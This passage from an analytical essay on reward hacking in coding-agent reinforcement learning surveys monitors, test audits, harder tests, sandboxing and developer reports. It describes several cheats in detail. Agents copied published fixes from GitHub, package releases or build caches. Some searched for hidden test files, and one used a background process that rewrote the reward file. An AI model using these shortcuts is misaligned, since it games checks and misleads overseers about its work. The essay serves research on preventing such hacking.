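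Opening the original change on GitHub leaves a record in the logs, so the near-disappearance of hacked successes probably reflects a real change in behaviour. The rise in clean successes is harder to interpret because every flagged success of the unmonitored model counts as a failure, although that model could have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. When researchers reran benchmarks without network access, models still solved most of the tasks for which they had previously copied the answer. Some of the 20-point gain therefore probably comes from the model no longer using the shortcut on tasks it could already solve.

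A fairer comparison would run both models without access to the history or the network, and score them on tests that were new to both. Neither model could then retrieve a fix, and the scoring would not involve the monitor.

### Wrong fixes in published training data

A behaviour monitor also does little to catch an agent's honest mistakes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (June 2026, since revised) estimates how often training data rewards such mistakes. The largest set it covers is 5,016 agent runs from SWE-smith, whose developers kept the runs because their patches passed the tests and used them to fine-tune a coding model.

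The audit ran a sample of these patches and the reference fixes on inputs written by a language model. Of 873 patches, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference on a case described in the issue. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. A model that reviewed them judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong, with a range of 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how the audit combined its reviewers. The corresponding figure was 5.4% for a second training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% for a third, Open-SWE-Traces. No person checked these verdicts.

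Some of the wrong patches are plain cheats. One recognised the seeds that the tests give to the random number generator and returned answers from a table. Another removed a login service's check for a secure connection. The rates of wrong patches are higher than the 1.2% that was enough to corrupt the puzzle models, but they are not directly comparable, because the puzzle cheats all used much the same trick, while most of the wrong patches seem to be partial fixes with little in common. The audit did not train a model on the wrong patches.

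The audit also measured how many tasks a model could pass with a wrong patch when it was trying to. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4%. The first version of the audit reported 28.6% because it counted three tasks where the only passing patch the model submitted was the correct fix. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. The tests were the same, so their strength depended on which model was trying to get past them. Both models saw part of the reference fix, which a model in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 found wrong patches that passed for 32.0% of the tasks.

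New tests can close many of these gaps, but they have to be run to confirm that they do. The audit produced a test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data, and each test passes on the reference and fails on the wrong fix. The audit's earlier attempt relied on a judge model to decide whether new tests blocked the wrong patches. The judge classified seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

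### What models gained from harder tests

Those tests had a reference fix to check against. Programming contests provide references on a larger scale, because most problems come with correct solutions by human programmers. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) used these solutions in *HARDTESTGEN* to make harder tests for 26,600 problems.

Language models are bad at typing out large, valid inputs, so He and colleagues mostly had GPT-4o write programs that generate them. Some of the programs produce random inputs, and others produce inputs for each kind of answer, such as "yes" and "no". A third group produces inputs meant to expose likely mistakes. For example, one problem is to compute the sum of the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A solution that walks each path separately is fast enough on random trees, which are shallow, but far too slow on a tree that is one long chain. GPT-4o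 describes faulty solutions like this one and then writes generators for inputs on which they fail. Up to eight of the human solutions supply the expected outputs, and a test set is kept only if two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

He et al. measured precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, or c / (c + w) in the counting model. For programs by a 7-billion-parameter model, precision rose from 61% with TACO, an existing collection of tests, to 79% with the new tests. On the hardest problems it rose from 18% to 56%. The new tests also accepted 92% of the correct programs, compared with 79% for TACO. On programs by human contestants, the new tests were slightly less precise than TACO's, perhaps because people less often submit the slow solutions that the new tests target.

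The gain in training was much smaller than the gain in precision. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests, and tested the resulting models on 105 new problems.

| Model | Chance that one attempt is correct | Problems solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| Trained with the harder tests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

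The last column amounts to 59, 60 and 68 problems. The harder tests look better on both measures, but the single-attempt scores differ by two or three points on a small set of problems. He and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on its own solutions without reinforcement learning. Training on solutions that passed the harder tests gave a better model than training on solutions picked at random, but every fine-tuned version scored lower than the original model on a single attempt.

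Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a more careful version of this comparison, fixing the analysis and the criteria for success in advance. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 250 short Python problems, using five random seeds for each of two rewards. One reward used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about a hundred generated tests per problem. Zhang repeated the procedure with two more models from other developers.

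The model's training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the weak tests than with the strong ones, but the two trained models ended only 0.20 points apart on new problems. The 95% confidence interval excludes a gap of more than about 0.75 points. Zhang found no growth in the share of rewarded solutions that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones, either during the 400 training steps or in a continuation to 800. About half of these solutions were wrong. The rest failed because of errors in the generated tests, unclear conventions, invalid inputs or time limits.

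The untrained models already made most of the mistakes seen after training. In the cases Zhang examined most closely, the wrong programs were all different, so training had no single trick to reinforce. Correct and wrong solutions that passed the tests earned the same reward, as in the table for the function f. Training with the weak tests left errors in place without introducing new ones. The models were small and the programs short, and no solution contained the kind of tampering that the puzzle allowed.

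Harder tests can also help a model while it works on a repair. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that an agent which writes both the patch and the test may misread the issue the same way in both. It gives the two jobs to separate agents. One writes a test without seeing any patch, and software then freezes the test so that the other agent cannot change it. The other agent revises the code until the test passes. The design combines an access limit with a new oracle.

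Both agents began as the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Tao and colleagues trained the test writer to produce tests that fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix, and gave a higher reward to tests that also separate known correct patches from known wrong ones. The share of SWE-bench Verified issues for which it wrote a valid test rose from 22.2% to 62.2%. They trained the repair agent separately, then combined each version with tests from different sources.

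| Source of the tests | Issues solved, untrained repair agent | Issues solved, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test writer | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test writer | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Developers' own tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Both repair agents did worse with poor tests than with none, because poor tests led them to pursue the wrong behaviour. The trained pair solved 11.4 points more than the untrained repair agent working alone. Training the repair agent accounted for 7.1 points of that gain and the tests for 4.3, though the tests required extra computing for each issue.

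Tao and colleagues also trained the repair agent with generated tests as feedback. It ended at 70.9%, compared with 72.6% when the feedback came from the developers' own tests. Part of the reward in both cases depended on the full official test suite, which may be why the quality of the feedback mattered so little. The gains also depend on the programming language. The test writer, trained only on Python, wrote valid tests for 66.7% of Rust issues but only 2.4% of Java issues.

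### Does the verifier have to keep changing?

GenProg stopped producing wrong patches after Qi and colleagues strengthened the tests twice, with no change to its search space. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, makes a model more likely to write whatever has just earned a reward, so a loophole that is rare at first can become common.

GRPO reinforces rare successes especially strongly. Suppose that none of eight attempts solves a hard task, but one passes by exploiting a loophole missing from the developer's list of bans. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so that attempt's advantage is about +2.65, compared with +1 if half the group had passed. Even if the developer has banned every known loophole, exploiting the unlisted one is the only behavior rewarded on this task. If the same trick works on other tasks, the model is likely to use it there too. A fixed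 test suite and a fixed list of bans can both become ineffective in this way.

*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, mainly argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model improves, because a stronger model finds more places where a proxy differs from what the user wants. It concludes that developers have to keep rebuilding the verifier (its word for the oracle) alongside the model.

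Its clearest example comes from web pages, which the team first scored with a judge model that read the code and looked at screenshots. During training, models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. The team then switched to a judge that clicks through the page in a browser and assesses what happens. With the new judge, code length stayed stable and the models did better on the team's test set. The audit results for Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5.5 also fit the argument, since the stronger model got past the same tests far more often.

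But the Qwen Team goes too far in calling reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimizing an imperfect reward. It cites Skalse and colleagues for this claim, but they wrote that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. Zhang's models trained on weak tests and exploited them no more at the end than at the start. The puzzle models' cheating rate stayed low under a fixed penalty, because any cheat had to change the files in a way that a comparison would show. The outcome in such cases depends on whether the check covers every route to the reward, since if it does, a stronger model has no exploits left to find.

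Access limits also stay effective longer than lists of suspect behaviour. A model cannot learn to read a commit that is no longer in its container, however long it trains, though it may find another route, as agents did after developers removed the later commits.

To test the argument directly, one could train the same model twice, once with the list of patterns frozen at the start and once with regular updates, and score both versions with checks not used in training. If the two versions kept scoring equally well as they became much more capable, the Qwen Team would be wrong about that kind of task. The team's own experiment compared an updated monitor with no monitor, so it shows that monitoring helped but not that the updates were necessary.

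Updating a verifier can also make it worse. For tasks in which an agent writes a whole project, the Qwen Team used another agent as the judge and repeatedly revised its instructions. The team measured how often the judge picked the best of several versions of the same project, as determined by the project's own tests. The judge was right 57.9% of the time after the first revision and 67.4% after the fourth. The fifth revision added more detailed rules, and the figure fell to 59.6%. The team noticed the drop because it had the projects' tests, but it uses such judges for tasks that usually lack them.

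## What developers report about their own environments

The training experiments with weak and strong tests used small models and short programs. Developers who train large models on real repositories work at a much bigger scale, and some report the cheating they found. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models, and each update drew on about 25,000 attempts. But these developers rarely train a comparison model without the safeguards, and the people who built the environment also count the cheats. Their reports are therefore good evidence that a kind of cheating occurs, but much weaker evidence that a remedy worked.

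### How agents reached the finished fix

Xiaomi gives five cases of agents going after a published fix instead of working one out:

- On a pytest bug, the agent installed a newer release of pytest and read its source code.
- On an Astropy bug, it downloaded the current version of the faulty file from GitHub.
- On a Matplotlib bug, it cloned the latest repository and read the relevant file there.
- On a Django bug, it read the change history of the original ticket.
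- On a Sphinx bug, it listed the available releases to find a newer one to compare.

In the Sphinx case, the agent reasoned that "the issue is likely fixed in later versions." Many programmers would think the same and check those versions, so a rule against malicious-looking commands would miss most of these cases. The pytest case also shows a gap in a common access limit. Cursor's benchmark reruns blocked the network but left package registries open, so an agent could still install a release that already contains the fix.

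Other agents found the answer without network access. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on a mixture of coding, terminal and office tasks. In its CodeWorld tasks, the agent has to write a feature that already exists in the published project. Copies of the missing code remained in build folders, duplicate source directories, package archives and caches. One agent copied the implementation from a build folder into the directory where it was supposed to write its own.

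In an early run, agents copied a solution in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward, so an attempt with copying was about five times as likely to earn a reward as one without. The tasks were hard, and a screening model had failed all eight of its attempts on about 83% of them, so copying was often the easiest way to succeed. In the Qwen Team's runs, where honest attempts passed far more often, retrieving a solution gave a much smaller advantage.

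Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) reported similar behaviour in its model GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, the model fetched solutions from GitHub during training and searched the file system for hidden evaluation files. It also chained commands to find secret test cases and feed them into a solution script. GLM-5.2 attempted these exploits more often than its predecessor, GLM-5.1, which fits the Qwen Team's argument that stronger models find more gaps.

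### Closing the routes

The first of Xiaomi's four measures changes the model before reinforcement learning begins. The team collected cheats from early experiments and turned them into training examples, in which MiMo reflects on the faulty reasoning, revises it and continues from the task description. This is a soft restriction, because it makes copying less likely but does not block any way of doing it. Xiaomi says the examples improved the model's alignment but gives no figure.

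The second measure, environment preparation, limits what an agent can access. Xiaomi removed build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that could reveal the solution, along with all commits after the task's starting point. It cut the containers off from the network and kept the third-party packages needed to rebuild the project offline. Zhang and colleagues made much the same changes after discovering the copying in Maco-RL. They also restored the protected test files before scoring, so an agent gained nothing by editing them.

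For the third measure, adversarial screening, Xiaomi had a separate "hack agent" look for ways to cheat in the cleaned environments. It found many that nobody had seen in training and that the cleaning had missed. Xiaomi closed them and repeated the process until the agent could not find a successful exploit in any environment. The screening finds where the restrictions have failed but does not itself add restrictions or tests.

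A clean result depends on how good the hack agent is. A stronger agent might well find hacks that Xiaomi's missed, just as the newer Claude Sonnet got past more of the SWE-bench tests than the older one. The model in training also keeps changing after the screening ends.

Z.ai instead blocked individual actions. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on GLM-5.2, describes a two-stage filter in which simple rules flag suspect tool calls and a language model then judges whether each flagged call is a shortcut. If it is, the system blocks the call and returns dummy data, and the attempt continues. Rules alone would also stop an agent that downloads a file for a legitimate reason, and a judge that read every call would need far more computing. According to FriendliAI's *GLM 5.2*, Z.ai used the same combination of rules and a judge to stop unauthorised downloads when it ran the NL2Repo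 benchmark.

Blocking a call preserves the rest of the attempt, which a penalty would throw away. An agent that receives dummy data can still solve the task and earn its reward honestly. The rules are the weak point, since a call they fail to flag never reaches the judge.

### Auditing attempts during training

Xiaomi's fourth measure, a behaviour monitor, belongs partly to both responses. The team regularly audited records of attempts for new shortcuts and used what it found to clean the environments further. On most coding tasks, a grading agent also compared the 16 attempts in each group. If it confirmed that an attempt depended on a leaked answer, that attempt's reward was set to 0 before the group's average was calculated.

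Suppose six of the 16 attempts pass honestly, four pass by copying and six fail. MiMo's basic advantage is the reward minus the group average. Without the correction, the average is 0.625 and every passing attempt gets +0.375, copied or not. With the correction, the average falls to 0.375, so each honest pass gets +0.625 and each copy gets −0.375.

If only the copies pass, every reward in the group becomes 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. This is better than a partial penalty, which would still reinforce the copies, but it also means the correction does not discourage copying on the hardest tasks, where the model has the most incentive to copy.

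Confirmed cheats stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run for both MiMo models. This figure has the same weakness as the Qwen Team's count of clean successes, since a low rate could mean few cheats or checks that missed them. Xiaomi applied all four measures together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

In one comparison, Xiaomi trained the smaller model on code alone, with and without the grading agent. Besides catching copies, this agent ranks the passing patches and gives the better ones a larger share of the positive advantage. Without it, attempts grew rapidly longer. Separate audits found that the model increasingly swallowed exceptions, relaxed validation checks and changed settings specific to the evaluation, as one would expect from a model that has learned to avoid visible failures. With the agent, the model tended to write smaller patches that stayed within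 the request. Xiaomi gives no counts for these habits, but this comparison is better evidence than its before-and-after accounts.

A lenient judge can do damage even without any copying. In Maco-RL's office tasks, a judge model that was part of the scoring gave full marks to an attempt in which the system had rejected 90 tool calls as malformed. Two steps later, all 256 office attempts in use contained such errors, and the reward collapsed.

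Zhang and colleagues went back to an earlier checkpoint and subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each malformed call, but training deteriorated again. They then shortened the attempts, and it collapsed a third time. Finally, they ended an attempt with zero reward at its first malformed call, and training stayed stable for the remaining 100 steps. They kept the earlier changes in place, so the last rule may not be the only reason training stayed stable. The small deduction evidently did not outweigh the unearned reward from the judge.

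### Checking the checks before training

Developers also try to find bad tests before a model can exploit them. Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each task four times. An auditing agent then worked out what a correct solution requires, judged the four patches and compared its verdicts with the test results. A passing patch judged wrong suggests that the tests are too weak, and a failing patch judged correct suggests that they are too strict. If a task had a reference fix, Xiaomi also ran the tests eight times before and after applying it, to remove tasks whose results varied.

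For its later model, GLM-5.3, Z.ai used agents to build some of the graders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai built each grader without giving it the reference solution, and counted its verdicts only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected untouched or unfinished work. These checks are a sensible minimum, but the original two tests for the function f would pass them and still accept the `a == 1` patch. A grader also has to reject plausible wrong answers, and running four attempts per task, as Xiaomi did, is one way to find some.

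Xiaomi's security tasks show how much a precise oracle can achieve. The agent must write an input that triggers one particular bug in a C or C++ project. Xiaomi compares the type of memory error and the crash location with those in the original bug report. Accepting any crash would be too lenient, because a complex project may have dozens of others that the agent could trigger. Requiring that the input not crash the patched version would reject correct inputs if the patch is incomplete, and a judge model gives different verdicts on different runs. The task description also comes from the bug report, so the instructions and the check cannot easily conflict, but few ordinary bugs come with such an exact report.

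### A verifier that treats the agent's code as hostile

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, designed their checks from the start on the assumption that the agent's code might attack them. Their benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests in which the agent keeps building on its own code. Because the verifier must run that code, it has four sets of protections:

- Against tampering, it rebuilds the program from source in a separate container and runs it as a user that cannot write the reward file or read the expected outputs. It stops the agent's processes before scoring, and it gives zero if the build fails or fewer tests run than expected.
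- Against memorised answers, it generates new inputs for the speed tests and checks correctness and speed on different inputs. It also changes some of the public tests, so that copying their published answers does not work.
- Against handing the work to existing software, 56 of the tasks have no network beyond the model itself. The verifier scans the workspace for foreign programs, and two of the verifiers compare the structure of the code with the original's to catch copies with new variable names.
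- Against passing without doing the work, it includes tests that the previous version fails, and programs that a correct interpreter must reject.

The first and third sets mostly limit access, while the second and fourth strengthen the oracle. Zeng and colleagues then attacked their own verifiers and fixed what they found. In one attack, a background process rewrote the reward file after scoring. In another, a program stored its answers to repeated inputs and appeared to run an encryption function 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The stored answers would have passed the tests, so only a change in how the verifier measured speed could expose the trick. The verifier now changes the input on every timed call.

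The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks. That low rate is consistent with very little successful cheating, but it could also reflect how hard the tasks are, and Zeng and colleagues do not measure how often each model tried to cheat. They devised the attacks they blocked, and a model trained against the verifier for weeks might find others.

Ordinary overfitting remained common. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web-page layout engine that passed every public test but got the sizes of floating elements wrong. The public tests had two cases for floating elements, and the hidden ones had 22.

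The table compares the four projects.

| Project | Restrictions | Stronger or additional checks | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6 | Alignment data, cleaned containers, no later commits, no open network | Audited tests, repeated runs, grading agent, zero reward for confirmed copies | Confirmed cheats under 2% of attempts in the final run |
| Maco-RL | Leaked copies and revealing history removed, test files restored | Stricter scoring of tool calls in office tasks | Copying in 42.84% of rewarded CodeWorld attempts in an early run, with no later figure |
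| GLM-5.2 | Suspect calls blocked and answered with dummy data | Judge model for flagged calls | More cheating than GLM-5.1 |
| Multi-step SWE | Agent's code runs without privileges, no open network in 56 of 69 tasks | New inputs, altered public tests, scans for copied code | Known attacks on the verifiers blocked, with no cheating rate per model |

### Why a failure costs more in training

A wrong patch does little harm to a repair tool, whereas Maco-RL lost about 60 training steps by returning to earlier checkpoints three times. That problem was easy to see because the reward collapsed. Successful cheating raises the reward, so a developer who watches only the training curve will mistake it for progress and continue training.

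Cheating can also spread to other tasks, as it did from the arithmetic puzzle to ordinary programming problems. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which training on low-stakes cheats led models to new kinds of cheating and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. Similarly, Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production training found that models that had learned to cheat in real coding environments also misbehaved in ways unrelated to passing tests. These experiments deliberately exposed models to cheating, so they show what can follow from it but are weak evidence of how often it happens in normal training.

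Agents can also do harm outside the repository, which a tool like GenProg could not do. In 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation got past the limits of their environment, so a restriction can itself fail.

Inoculation prompting, one of the remedies in Anthropic's study, is meant to change what a model learns from the cheats that get through. Khalifa and colleagues also tried it on their puzzle. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes prompts with very different wording. One tells the model that only dangerously misaligned systems would cheat. If the model cheats anyway, training rewards it for doing something it has just read is a sign of dangerous misalignment. Another tells the model that the run exists to find weak environments, so cheating counts as helpful. A model that cheats under this prompt has only followed an instruction, but a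 developer who uses it is asking for the cheating and, as in the puzzle experiment, will probably get it.
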